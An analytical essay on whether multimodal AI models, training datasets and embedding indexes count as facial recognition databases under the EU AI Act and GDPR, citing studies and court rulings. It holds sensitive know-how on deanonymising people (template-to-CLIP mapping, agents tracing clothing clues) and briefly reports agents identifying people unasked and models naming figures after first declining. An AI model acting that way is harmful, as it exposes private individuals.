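Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, came closer to how engineers evaluate recognition systems. They asked nine open models to score the similarity of pairs of faces from 0 to 100, then varied the threshold for a match. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of strangers wrongly matched equals the share of genuine pairs missed. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it was 8.5 per cent on a benchmark with about 20 pictures or video frames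 per person, and 34.4 per cent on one with about four. FaceLLM-8B, a model adapted for faces, had lower rates of 5.1 and 29.5 per cent. At an error rate of 8.5 per cent, a search through a million faces would return about 85,000 strangers.

Prompting a model to compare pictures pair by pair is also extremely slow. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a high-end processor to run 10,000 comparisons with each model, or almost three minutes per comparison, though each comparison covered many pairs of pictures. A recognition system with stored templates makes hundreds of comparisons per second. A developer could save time by storing and comparing the embeddings from a multimodal model's image encoder, but this would create an index, raising the question of whether that index is legally a facial recognition database.

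All these models are older than the current generation, and most of the open ones are small, so the best models today may do considerably better. The results still show that a model that is good at describing pictures is not necessarily good at verification. For example, it may correctly describe a man's beard, glasses and approximate age but be unable to tell him from his brother.

### Clues around the face

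A photograph often contains clues to someone's identity other than the face, such as a name badge, a school crest or the sign above a shop. A badge is easy to read, but combining weaker clues used to take someone hours, which made people harder to identify. AI agents now do much of that work.

The best measurements of whether AI models can identify people use text, not faces. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested agents built on language models with data from the Netflix Prize, a contest for which the company released film ratings without customers' names. In the version of the task with the fewest clues, the agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. The agents sometimes linked data to individuals even when nobody had asked them to identify anyone.

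*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a test closer to everyday use. The researchers removed names, account handles and personal links from public profiles but kept details such as institutions, interests and the names of acquaintances. They gave a description of each person to an agent with web search and found that such agents could identify people on their own. This may have been easier than identifying someone who had been careful to stay anonymous, because the profiles came from people who had used their real identities.

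A multimodal model can turn a picture into a similar description. If the woman on the train wears a rowing club's jacket and has a laptop with her employer's logo, an agent could search for the company's employees who row. Neither blurring her face nor removing every face from the training data would prevent this. These experiments do not establish how often it would work with photographs. When a model is said to have "recognised" someone in an uncropped picture, it may have used details such as clothing more than the face.

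### Looking a face up

A model connected to a face search service can identify people who were not in its training data. The model sends the service a picture, rather than the words it would send in an ordinary web search, and interprets the results. Accuracy depends almost entirely on the service's index.

OpenAI drew a similar distinction in 2023. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the company told the New York Times that GPT-4 could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but did not match faces to pictures across the internet as Clearview AI and the face search engine PimEyes do. The difference matters most for private individuals. Clearview can find the woman if its index contains one picture of her, whereas a model would probably need many captioned pictures of her to name her from memory.

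The two technologies can also work together without a gallery of named faces. Rubab and colleagues started with face templates from specialised recognition networks, which carry no names, and converted them into the kind of embedding that CLIP produces. They used 3,500 photographs of 350 people, computing a template a_i and a CLIP embedding c_i for each. They then found the matrix W that brings the converted templates as close as possible to the CLIP embeddings, after subtracting the average from each set:

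minimise Σ ‖a_i W − c_i‖²

This takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor and changes neither model. Rubab and colleagues then converted the templates of 150 other celebrities and compared them with the embeddings of 500 names. The best combination chose the right name 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 per cent when CLIP processed the photographs themselves. With templates from older types of network, accuracy was about 17 per cent.

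Anyone with a collection of unnamed templates, a list of candidates and free software could therefore name some of the people in the collection. This works only for people CLIP has already learned to name, so it mainly threatens celebrities. The result also weakens the assumption that a template is meaningless outside the system that produced it. Rubab and colleagues searched templates with phrases such as "a person wearing eyeglasses" and generated pictures from them with roughly the right age, sex and hairstyle, although recognition systems did not accept that the pictures showed the same person.

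### Refusal and inability

A chatbot that doesn't name the person in a photo may never have learned to link that face to a name, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. Most developers' statements concern refusal. Anthropic's *Vision*, the current documentation for its Claude models, lists naming people among the models' limitations and states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The rule makes no exception for public figures. The documentation's reference to the company's usage policy suggests that this limitation is a restriction Anthropic chose rather than a gap in what Claude has learned.

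In the system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI reported how often the model refused to identify people in photographs. Its testers used photographs of celebrities, members of Congress, and employees, who stood in for less public people. They could get the model to refuse more than 98 per cent of the requests. That figure measures how well the refusal training worked, not how many of the people GPT-4V could have named. It could probably have named most of the celebrities and few of the employees. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI wanted the refusals partly because it worried about places that require consent for the use of biometric data.

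Other developers have been more permissive about public figures. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout readily named Barack Obama from a photograph, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Models have also named public figures after first declining to identify them.

A model that cannot identify someone, rather than refusing to, gives a wrong answer. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes a test of InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, on four photographs each of several very famous people. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly every time. It recognised Cristiano Ronaldo in only one photograph and Lionel Messi in none, twice naming Messi as Ronaldo and once as the actor Chris Hemsworth. To argue that a model does not recognise people, a developer would need errors like these across a wide range of people, rather than a high refusal rate.

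Recognition can also affect a model's answers when nobody asks for a name. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) compares multimodal models' age estimates with those of a conventional age estimator that has no knowledge of identities. It reports that recognising a celebrity added 1.45 years to Gemini 3 Flash's disagreement with that estimator. The model probably draws on what it has learned about the celebrity as well as on how old the face looks. Refusing to name people would not remove this effect, because the model would still link the face to the person.

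## When a dataset, a search index or a model is a facial recognition database

The European Commission defines a facial recognition database as a collection that is organised for rapid search and that lets a computer match a new face against the stored ones. A store of face templates cannot do this without a network that turns the new face into a template and a program that compares the two. The definition must therefore cover a collection together with the software people would normally use to search it, but not a face index that nobody has built yet.

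### A table of image addresses and captions

The simplest case is a table like CommonPool's with only image addresses and captions. Anyone can search the captions for "Lionel Messi" and find the addresses of many pictures of him. Keeping the pictures on other people's servers doesn't exempt the table, because the Commission accepts that a facial recognition database may be decentralised. The table would also be useful to a recognition company, which needs faces with names attached.

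But a caption search needs a name, so it cannot start from a face as face recognition does. A passenger who photographs a stranger on a train cannot use the photo to search the table. To make that possible, someone would have to download the pictures, compute a template for each face and index the templates. At the 1.2 seconds per face that *CipherFace* reports for one widely used model, computing templates for 2.4 to 3.2 billion faces would take one processor 91 to 122 years, or 1,000 processors about five to six weeks. A large company could easily afford this, but it would be building a new collection.

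The table is therefore not a facial recognition database, although the index made from it would be. If the table counted as one, any image search engine that accepts a person's name would too.

### The same table with face coordinates

CommonPool's table also gives the coordinates of every face its detector found, so that the download script can blur them. Hong and colleagues point out that any user can also extract the faces with these coordinates. Someone building a recognition database could skip the roughly three quarters of pictures in which the detector found no face, and would not need to run a detector on the rest. The scraper in the Commission's worked example of a banned system also begins by detecting faces.

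But coordinates contain almost no information about identity. If a woman's face fills the rectangle from (212, 80) to (268, 150) in one picture, a stranger's face may fill the same rectangle in another, and her own face will probably be somewhere else in her next photograph. Sorting the table by coordinates would group faces by size, not by person. The table is still outside the definition, even though the coordinates make it easier for someone else to build a recognition database.

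Adding a column that groups faces by person could change this. Suppose a curator computes a template for every face, assigns the same number to faces that seem to belong to one person, and then deletes the templates. Nobody can match a new face against the finished table, but anyone with a picture already in it can use the file's hash to find its row, read the person's number and retrieve the other pictures of that person. The curator also had a searchable index of faces while the templates existed, and the Commission says that a facial recognition database may be temporary. The curator would have to rely on the exclusion for collections that nobody uses to recognise people, which is difficult to argue for a table that groups pictures by person.

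### How an embedding index works

Developers often compute an embedding for every picture in a training set, to find near-copies or to search the set by content. Let v₁ to vₙ be the embeddings of the stored pictures and q the embedding of the query, all scaled to length one. The similarity of the query to picture i is then

sᵢ = q · vᵢ

and the search returns the k pictures with the highest scores, which are called the query's nearest neighbours.

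Comparing a query with 12.8 billion embeddings one by one would be slow. A common solution is to sort the embeddings into groups of similar pictures in advance and store the centre of each group. The program compares the query with the centres first, and then only with the members of the closest groups. With 100,000 groups of 128,000 pictures each, searching the 20 closest groups takes about 2.7 million comparisons, almost 5,000 times fewer than a full search, though it may miss a close neighbour in another group. Such an index clearly meets the first part of the Commission's definition.

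LAION-5B, a set of five billion image-text pairs that preceded CommonPool, had a public search tool of this kind, called CLIP retrieval. The LAION-5B researchers argued that people could use it to find their own pictures and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues object that others could use it to gather personal information. The website is no longer accessible, but anyone can run the code on their own computer. The tool let users search for pictures with text. Because CLIP's embeddings of text and pictures are comparable, an index of this kind can also take a photograph as the query.

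### Whether an embedding index can match faces

The second part of the definition depends on what makes two embeddings similar. CLIP learned to match whole pictures with captions, so its embeddings reflect the setting, objects, clothing and style as well as the people. A search with the blogger's beach photograph will probably return her friend's copy first, then pictures of other women on other beaches. A picture of her at the office would be closer to pictures of other offices than to the beach photograph.

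Celebrities are different, because CLIP has learned to link many of their faces to names. Searching with a photograph of Messi may well return other photographs of him, though his football shirt also helps. In tests by Rubab and colleagues, CLIP was far better at naming much-photographed people than others, and an index of its embeddings is probably also better at grouping pictures of them. This evidence is indirect, because the tests measured how well CLIP chose a name from a list, not how well it found another picture of the same person.

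The result also depends on what the developer puts into the index:

| What the index contains | What a photograph of a private individual is likely to return |
|---|---|
| File hashes | Identical files only |
| CLIP embeddings of whole pictures | Near-copies and similar scenes |
| CLIP embeddings of cropped faces | People of similar appearance, sometimes including the right one |
| Face templates | Other pictures of the same person |

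An index of face templates can match faces. An index of cropped faces, which would be easy to build from CommonPool's face coordinates, is a harder case. Cropping removes the background, so the face has much more influence on the embedding, but CLIP was not trained to tell similar-looking people apart.

The main objection to applying the ban to an index of whole pictures is that the index ranks scenes and never decides whether two faces match. If it counted because it sometimes finds the right person, most search engines that accept a picture would count too. Someone who wanted the ban to cover these indexes could argue that recognition need not be a database's only purpose, and that a recognition system doesn't have to be certain, since Clearview gives its customers up to 120 candidates rather than one definite answer.

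The objection is convincing for private individuals, so an ordinary index of whole pictures is probably outside the definition. It is less convincing for celebrities, and the ban has no exception for them. A regulator could settle the matter for a particular index with a test. It would choose people who appear in the index, search with new photographs of them in different clothes and places, and calculate

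R(k) = searches with another picture of the person among the first k results ÷ all searches

Celebrities and private individuals would need separate results. If R(120) were 2 per cent for private individuals and 70 per cent for politicians, the developer could hardly deny that its index can recognise politicians, and would have to argue instead that nobody uses it for that purpose.

Developers who only want to remove duplicates can avoid most of this problem. They can compute the embeddings, delete one image from each pair whose similarity exceeds a high threshold, such as 0.95, and then delete the embeddings. The threshold would catch the friend's copy of the beach picture but usually not a different photograph of the same woman.

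### The argument that model weights are a database

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. If a model can name people from photographs, one could argue that its weights are a facial recognition database:

1. The model matches faces to names.
2. The developer obtained the faces and names through untargeted scraping.
3. The storage format is irrelevant, so information in weights counts just as much as information in a table.

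The first premise is true of many models, at least for celebrities, but it is not enough to support the argument. In the Commission's definition, a computer compares the new face with "images in the database". A chatbot that names Barack Obama calculates which words are likely to follow the photograph and the question, without comparing the photograph with stored pictures of him. Its answer shows that the model can recognise Obama, but a system could do that without a database.

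The second premise is plausible for a model trained entirely on a web crawl, but harder to prove if the developer also used licensed photographs, because a correct answer does not show which picture the model learned from. The identity inference test by Hintersdorf and colleagues can indicate that a person's pictures were in the training data, but not how the developer obtained them. A developer might also argue that its crawler only filled a training set and that a separate program later produced the weights. This defence is weak because a facial recognition company also computes its templates after the crawl.

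The third premise is the most disputed. Regulators and courts have disagreed about whether a model contains its training data, although the rulings below concern data protection and copyright, not the scraping ban.

### What regulators and courts have decided about training data in models

In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model contains no personal data because it holds fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, not information about particular people. In its view, storing the model is therefore not processing personal data, although the model's inputs and outputs may contain such data.

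Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, according to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued the opinion at the request of Ireland's authority. Information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A model that readily names a local councillor from a photograph would probably fail this test.

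The EDPB's reasoning supports the third premise, but it also helps developers. The board observes that AI models usually contain only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships, not records that someone could isolate or link. Information stored as parameters may well be personal data without being organised for retrieval.

The Munich Regional Court went further in a copyright case in November 2025. GEMA, a German music rights society, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, the chatbot gave recognisable lyrics without searching the web. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court held that the models contained reproductions of the lyrics, which were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced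 by chance.

OpenAI argued that the plaintiff must identify a distinct data record in the model. The court disagreed. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy of a song even though compression discards part of the recording, and to a type of JPEG file in which the information about a picture is scattered. It did not need to decide exactly how memorisation works, because the model could reproduce the lyrics.

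A week earlier, the High Court in London had seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". But Getty had argued that the model was an infringing copy as soon as it was made, because training it involved copying. The High Court was therefore not weighing the kind of evidence that GEMA presented in Munich, where the chatbot had reproduced the works. The judge also limited her answer to "the specific facts with which I am concerned", in a passage reproduced in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, so her ruling leaves open whether other models can contain copies of their training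 data.

A second Munich case is more relevant to whether weights resemble a database. GEMA sued Suno, a US company whose model generates music, over six songs. GEMA's testers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and the model produced music that resembled the originals. Suno argued that a copy requires a stable, addressable memory state that anyone can reproduce repeatedly, whatever the context. In July, LG München I (2026) replied that the model did contain such a state, and that someone with full access to the parameters could reach it repeatedly.

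These rulings may be overturned. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reported in August that the judgment against OpenAI was under appeal, and according to CMS, the Suno judgment is not yet final. Getty also has permission to appeal, and Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge who granted it saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating incidental memorisation as copying.

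Even if the Munich rulings are upheld, they support only part of the argument that a model is a facial recognition database. An MP3 file contains a song, but that doesn't make it a database of songs. Recognising a face is also different from reproducing a work, since a model may be able to name Obama without being able to reproduce any photograph of him.

### Whether anyone can search or list the weights

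The Commission defines a database as "any collection of data, or information" and does not mention records. This weakens the argument developers can make that a model is not a database because its weights are not a collection of records.

They can also point out that nobody can list the people a model recognises. A tester can only try names one at a time, and cannot delete one person's entry. This is an important practical difference from a recognition company's index, but the definition requires only search, and a user who uploads a photograph and receives a name within seconds has done something very similar to searching.

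The words "specially organized" are more helpful to developers. Training organises a multimodal model's weights to predict captions or the next words of a text. The ability to name people is a by-product, and no identifiable part of the model is arranged by person.

Some other neural networks do have such a part. Engineers often train face recognition networks by making them choose among the people in the training set. The final layer then has one row of weights, wₖ, for each person k. If v is the embedding of a new face, the network's answer is

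answer = the person k for whom wₖ · v is largest

Each row of this layer works like a template. A network trained on 100,000 people has 100,000 rows, and its developer can list them, delete one or compare a new face with all of them. Developers usually discard the layer after training because they need only the rest of the network to compute templates. If a company scraped the faces from the web and kept the layer, the layer's weights would be a facial recognition database.

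The weights of an ordinary multimodal model are probably not a facial recognition database, because nobody has organised them for finding people and the model does not compare new faces with stored ones. This is less certain than for the table of addresses, because a user can get a name from a finished model without building anything further. It would be less certain still if a developer trained the model further on scraped, named portraits so that it could identify people. The EDPB makes a similar distinction in data protection law, where it considers that a model designed to supply personal data about people in its training set cannot be anonymous.

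### An assistant that sends a face to a search engine

Suppose the passenger uploads his photograph of the stranger to a chatbot, which sends it to a face search service and reports her name. The chatbot's own weights may contain nothing about her. The chatbot seems outside the ban, because paragraph 233 of the Commission's guidelines treats an internet search for one person's face as targeted scraping.

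However, face search services usually search an index of faces they have already collected, because searching the whole internet for each request would be too slow. Although the passenger's request is targeted, it relies on an index filled by an untargeted crawl. If paragraph 233 protected the whole service, Clearview could argue that each customer searches for one person, and the ban would hardly apply to anyone. The paragraph is better read as covering only the search, leaving the Commission to judge the index separately.

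The paragraph fits an AI agent that does run a new search. The agent might notice a rowing club's badge on the stranger's jacket, open the club's website and compare her face with the 40 team photographs there. Its small, temporary collection of faces could in theory be a database. But the agent would have gathered the pictures to find one person and could discard them after answering, so there is a strong case for treating the scraping as targeted.

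A developer that only forwards the photograph to another company's service probably doesn't break the scraping ban, even if that company built its index illegally. Searching an existing index neither creates nor expands a database. The counterargument is that the chatbot gives millions of people convenient access to the index and may help pay for its expansion. Other rules on identification and data protection may apply to the developer, but Article 5(1)(e) does not clearly cover it. If the developer runs the search service itself, it is also responsible for how it fills the index.

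Whether the developer keeps the results also matters. Suppose the chatbot handles a million face searches a day and saves 20 new pictures from each, with their templates, to speed up later searches. If none were duplicates, it would have three billion pictures after 150 days, about as many as Clearview had in 2021. Each search would have targeted one person, but the developer would own an index of people whom nobody had singled out in advance. Paragraph 230, which stops companies from assembling an untargeted collection through a series of targeted searches, would probably apply. A developer that wants to rely on paragraph 233 should therefore delete the pictures and templates after each answer.

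## When a photograph of a face becomes biometric data under the GDPR

A training crawl that falls outside the EU ban on face scraping must still comply with the GDPR, which applies whenever a company collects or stores personal data. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026), the EDPB counts pictures, names and contact details as data that directly identify a person. A photograph can be personal data even if the developer doesn't know who is in it, as long as somebody could find out by means they are reasonably likely to use. Face search engines have made that easier.

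Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data and several other "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. No developer can get explicit consent from everyone in billions of photographs. If Article 9 covered every photograph of a face, training on web images would be close to impossible in the EU.

### Capability and purpose

Under Article 4(14), biometric data is personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms the person's unique identification. The article gives facial images as an example, but under Recital 51 a photograph counts only when someone processes it by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. A face template computed from a beach photograph is therefore biometric data, but the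 photograph itself, stored on a developer's server, is only personal data.

Article 9 restricts biometric data only when someone processes it to identify a person uniquely. A developer can therefore hold data that could identify people without breaching the biometric part of Article 9, provided identification is not the aim.

The AI Act's own definition of biometric data, in Article 3(34), does not require that the data allow unique identification. This lets the Act regulate systems that guess emotions or ethnicity from faces without identifying anyone. Measurements of a smile might be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The broader definition does not widen the ban on face scraping, because Article 5(1)(e) refers to "facial images" and does not use the term "biometric data".

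### Blurring, embedding, deduplication and training

A developer that wants to blur faces must first detect them. A face detector analyses physical features, so it may well carry out "specific technical processing", but its output is a rectangle around the face, which does not allow anyone to identify the person. Detection for blurring therefore does not produce biometric data as the GDPR defines it.

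It is less clear whether a general image embedding is biometric data. A CLIP embedding is often enough to name a celebrity, so it arguably allows identification. But developers usually compute these embeddings to filter pictures or find near-duplicates, and Article 9 would not restrict them as biometric data unless the developer used them to identify people.

The riskiest operation is deduplication by person, which uses face templates to limit how many pictures of one person are used in training. The templates clearly meet the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14), even if the developer only wants a count and never learns a name. Counting the pictures requires matching those that show the same person and distinguishing that person from everyone else.

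The EDPB considered a similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. A shop that stores templates to recognise returning visitors is uniquely identifying them, even if it only wants to continue a customised advertisement. Estimating customers' age and sex without creating templates does not count as unique identification. By that reasoning, Article 9 applies to deduplication by person as soon as the developer computes the templates, and deleting them an hour later does not undo the breach. The developer can avoid the problem by comparing whole pictures instead.

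The training step produces no separate record of the woman's face. If the finished model can name Barack Obama, one could argue that training was technical processing whose result allows his identification. But the developer trained the model to predict captions or text, so the condition in Article 9 is probably not met. That is probably true even if the developer knew from earlier models that training on web captions teaches a model to name celebrities, because foreseeing a side effect is different from pursuing it. A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests has some evidence that it did not want the model to have this ability. A company that trained a model on named portraits to recognise the people in them would have no such defence.

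### Legitimate interests

Even when Article 9 does not apply, the developer needs a legal basis under Article 6 to process the photographs. The EDPB considers consent unrealistic for scraping, since the developer has no relationship with the people concerned. It adds that the absence of a robots.txt file on a website does not count as their consent. Most private developers instead rely on Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the interests or rights of the people affected override it.

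The developer can usually show a legitimate interest, because the EDPB accepts purposes such as building a conversational assistant. It is harder to show that processing faces is necessary for that purpose. The developer must consider whether a less intrusive method would work equally well, and Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's curators got similar benchmark results from models trained with and without blurred faces. A company that leaves faces visible should be able to explain what it gains. A company building an image generator can say that the model must learn what faces look like, but it would still have to consider synthetic or licensed portraits.

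The balancing test depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB considers people who make data visible to everyone more likely to expect others to use it, and it regards a freely accessible blog as more public than a restricted social media post. This counts against the woman who posted the beach photograph much more than against a child playing behind her, who published nothing, although even the woman could hardly have foreseen multimodal models in 2016.

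A platform's scraping policy also affects whether its users can reasonably expect developers to train on what they upload. In examples from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), users can expect this if the platform permits scraping and tells them so, but not if it forbids scraping through robots.txt and CAPTCHAs. Respecting robots.txt therefore helps a developer under the GDPR, although not under the AI Act's ban. "Targeted" also means different things under the two laws. For the EDPB, a crawl limited to pages in one language can be targeted. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, the same crawl would be untargeted because it does not aim at particular people.

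Two of the EDPB's worked examples involve similar uses of data, though none concerns photographs. In one, a company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no extra safeguards, cannot rely on legitimate interests. In the other, a text developer generally can rely on them if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public, limits memorisation, lists its sources and helps people exercise their rights. An image developer would struggle to copy the text developer's approach exactly, because a photograph often shows people other than the person who published it.

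Objections are harder to handle for faces than for text. Suppose a woman asks a developer to remove every picture of her. If she supplies a picture's web address, the developer can delete that picture. To find the others, it would have to compute a template of her face and compare it with templates of all the other faces in the collection. She could give explicit consent for her own template, but not for other people's. The GDPR does not require a company to identify people solely to comply with it, so the developer may keep the other pictures until she finds them herself.

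The EDPB's position is still provisional, since its consultation closed only on 30 October 2026. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, urged the board to go further. By contrast, Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's analysis, objects that the board admits how hard compliance is but does not always adjust its requirements to reflect this.

National regulators have differed more sharply. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted in June 2025 that developers can base scraping on legitimate interests. It expects them to define collection criteria in advance, delete irrelevant data and skip sites that use technical measures to oppose scraping. The Dutch authority had concluded in May 2024 that scraping by private organisations is almost always illegal, partly because it did not accept a purely commercial interest as legitimate. In October 2024, in a case about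 a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' data to sponsors, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful. The judgment removes one Dutch objection to scraping, but not the concern that a broad crawl will collect sensitive data.

### Religion, health and other sensitive facts

A photograph can reveal sensitive facts even if nobody computes a template from it. It may show a man praying in a mosque, a patient on a dialysis machine or two women kissing at their wedding. Article 9 also covers personal data that reveal religious beliefs, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation, as well as data about health.

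Hong and colleagues found 142 pairs that contained a full name alongside such a fact. Of these, 42 concerned religion, 81 race or ethnicity and 22 sexual orientation, with some overlap. At that rate, about one pair in 90,000, there would be roughly 142,000 in all of CommonPool. The true number must be higher, because the search used English keywords and did not count what the pictures alone reveal.

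A literal reading of Article 9 might cover almost every portrait, since most suggest something about ethnicity. The EDPB avoided this result in its guidelines on video devices. Under these guidelines, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically special-category data, but Article 9 applies if the operator processes the footage to deduce special-category information, such as a health condition.

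The Court of Justice has taken a stricter approach. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned how Meta linked users' Facebook accounts to data about their visits to other websites and apps. The court held that the prohibition applies even if a company is not trying to obtain sensitive information. If a company collects a mixed dataset as a block and cannot separate the sensitive items at the time, one such item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Under that rule, a single sensitive caption among 90,000 could make a crawl unlawful.

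Developers can cite an earlier judgment, *GC and Others* (2019), to argue for a narrower duty. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive information about them. The court refused to exempt search engines from the prohibition on processing such information, but held that it binds an operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks.

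The EDPB thinks this reasoning can sometimes extend to scraping for AI training, but not as a general exemption. The processing must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways, and any sensitive data must be incidental, remain despite efforts to avoid it, and be difficult or impossible to detect beforehand. The developer must filter before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as they find it, test whether anyone can extract it from the model, and block it in the model's answers.

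A developer could fairly easily exclude pictures from patient forums and gay dating sites. Filtering individual photographs is more awkward, because a program must infer someone's religion before it can remove pictures that reveal it. The comparison with search engines is also open to challenge, because Google can remove a link, whereas the EDPB acknowledges that a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. In any case, a developer that computes face templates does so intentionally, so the *GC* reasoning does not help it.

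### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied similar reasoning to AI training in May 2025. Meta had announced that it would train its Llama models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The material included photographs and their captions, according to Meta's objection form, which Pesch reproduces in *AI hot mess*. A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the court to stop the training. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the request the next day. Meta began training on 27 May.

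The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. According to Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks*, the court took into account that Meta had told users about its plans in 2024 and about their right to object. The court reasoned that users who post publicly must know that anyone can see the posts and find them through search engines.

The court treated sensitive data differently depending on who had published them. Freshfields reports that when users shared sensitive data about themselves in a public profile or post, the court applied Article 9(2)(e), the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". For data about other people, the court drew on the case law on search engines. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, it held that the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal from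 the post or the training data. If a Muslim woman posts a photograph of herself in a headscarf, her data could fall under the exception, but a friend shown beside her would have to find the picture and request removal before the prohibition applied to the friend's data. This is more lenient than the EDPB's draft, which requires developers to filter and delete sensitive data without waiting for a request.

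The ruling is a weak precedent for a crawl of the open web. Meta could notify its users and give them an objection form, but a company that scrapes blogs usually has no contact with the people in the pictures. The ruling was also interim and does not bind other courts, although the law firm Loschelder (2025) notes that it is final. The judges indicated that they would refer the question about other people's sensitive data to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

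Pesch, a law professor, also criticises the Cologne court for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager and giving too much weight to a one-page press release from the Irish regulator, which was published the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. Two people who attended the hearing told her that Hamburg's data protection commissioner abandoned his earlier view that language models contain no personal data and announced steps to stop Meta in Germany. He dropped that plan after the judgment to keep the European position consistent. In August 2025, a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application because it was not urgent, so it did not assess the Cologne court's reasoning.

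### Whether public pictures are free to use

The Cologne court treated public visibility as a strong point in Meta's favour. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should give it much less weight and narrow what counts as "publicly available" information to limit indiscriminate scraping.

Their first argument is about context. The high school student in CommonPool who gave a news site a photograph from an LGBTQ+ event probably agreed to appear in the site's article, not in a training set. Circumstances also change after publication. Many site owners told AI crawlers to stay away only after CommonPool's last web snapshot, and its download script does not check sites' current robots.txt files. In the 2025 audit, 19 per cent of failed downloads failed because the script lacked permission to access the picture. That is about 4 per cent of the sample, or some 500 million pictures if the rate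 holds across CommonPool, although some of those sites may simply block automated downloads.

Hong and colleagues also doubt that opting out is a real remedy, because people must first discover that they are in a dataset. One person found their leaked medical records in LAION-5B and asked for the records to be removed. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

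Defenders of scraping can reply that search engines and web archives also reuse public pages for purposes their authors never considered. If every new use needed permission, much of the web would become unsearchable. The GDPR already gives public pictures some protection, since a developer must weigh the interests of the people in them. Those who publish openly also have less reason to be surprised by reuse. The EDPB says that the principle of collecting no more data than necessary does not forbid training on large volumes.

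This reply works fairly well for an adult who posts a self-portrait on a site that permits scraping. It works less well for everyone else in the crawl, because the balancing test depends on who uploaded a picture, whom it shows and what the site told its users, and CommonPool's table records none of this. A developer that cannot tell a self-portrait from a picture posted by a former partner has little basis for assumptions about what the person in it expected. The criticism is stronger against the laws of California and Oregon, which exempt much public information altogether, than against the GDPR, which treats public availability as one factor among several.

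### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to settle part of this dispute. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and operate AI, and a new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that end up in training sets. The member states opposed Article 88c in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October their negotiating position included a version of it, now called Article 88bis.

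Supporters and critics disagree about whether the new article would preserve the balancing test. KIberblick concludes that it would, because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the test. *AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation noyb, argues that the law would presume that a company's interest prevails, and that the promised safeguards repeat existing duties. KIberblick's reading fits the cross-reference better. If it is right, a developer that already relies on legitimate interests for photographs would gain more certainty than new freedom.

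The member states' exception for sensitive data is narrow, covering only data that are in a training set incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception resembles the EDPB's approach to leftover data and would give that approach stronger legal support than an analogy with search engines. Latvia objected in comments to the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality.

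Neither this exception nor a separate one for biometrics would clearly permit deduplication by face. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission's biometric exception covers verifying a person's identity with data that only they control, such as a template stored on their own phone. A developer's index of strangers' templates is not incidental, and the strangers do not control it.

The member states would also stop treating pseudonymised data as personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people concerned. A data broker might then remove names and web addresses from portraits and sell them to a developer as non-personal data. It would be doubtful to call portraits with recognisable faces non-personal, since the buyer could try to identify the people with a face search engine.

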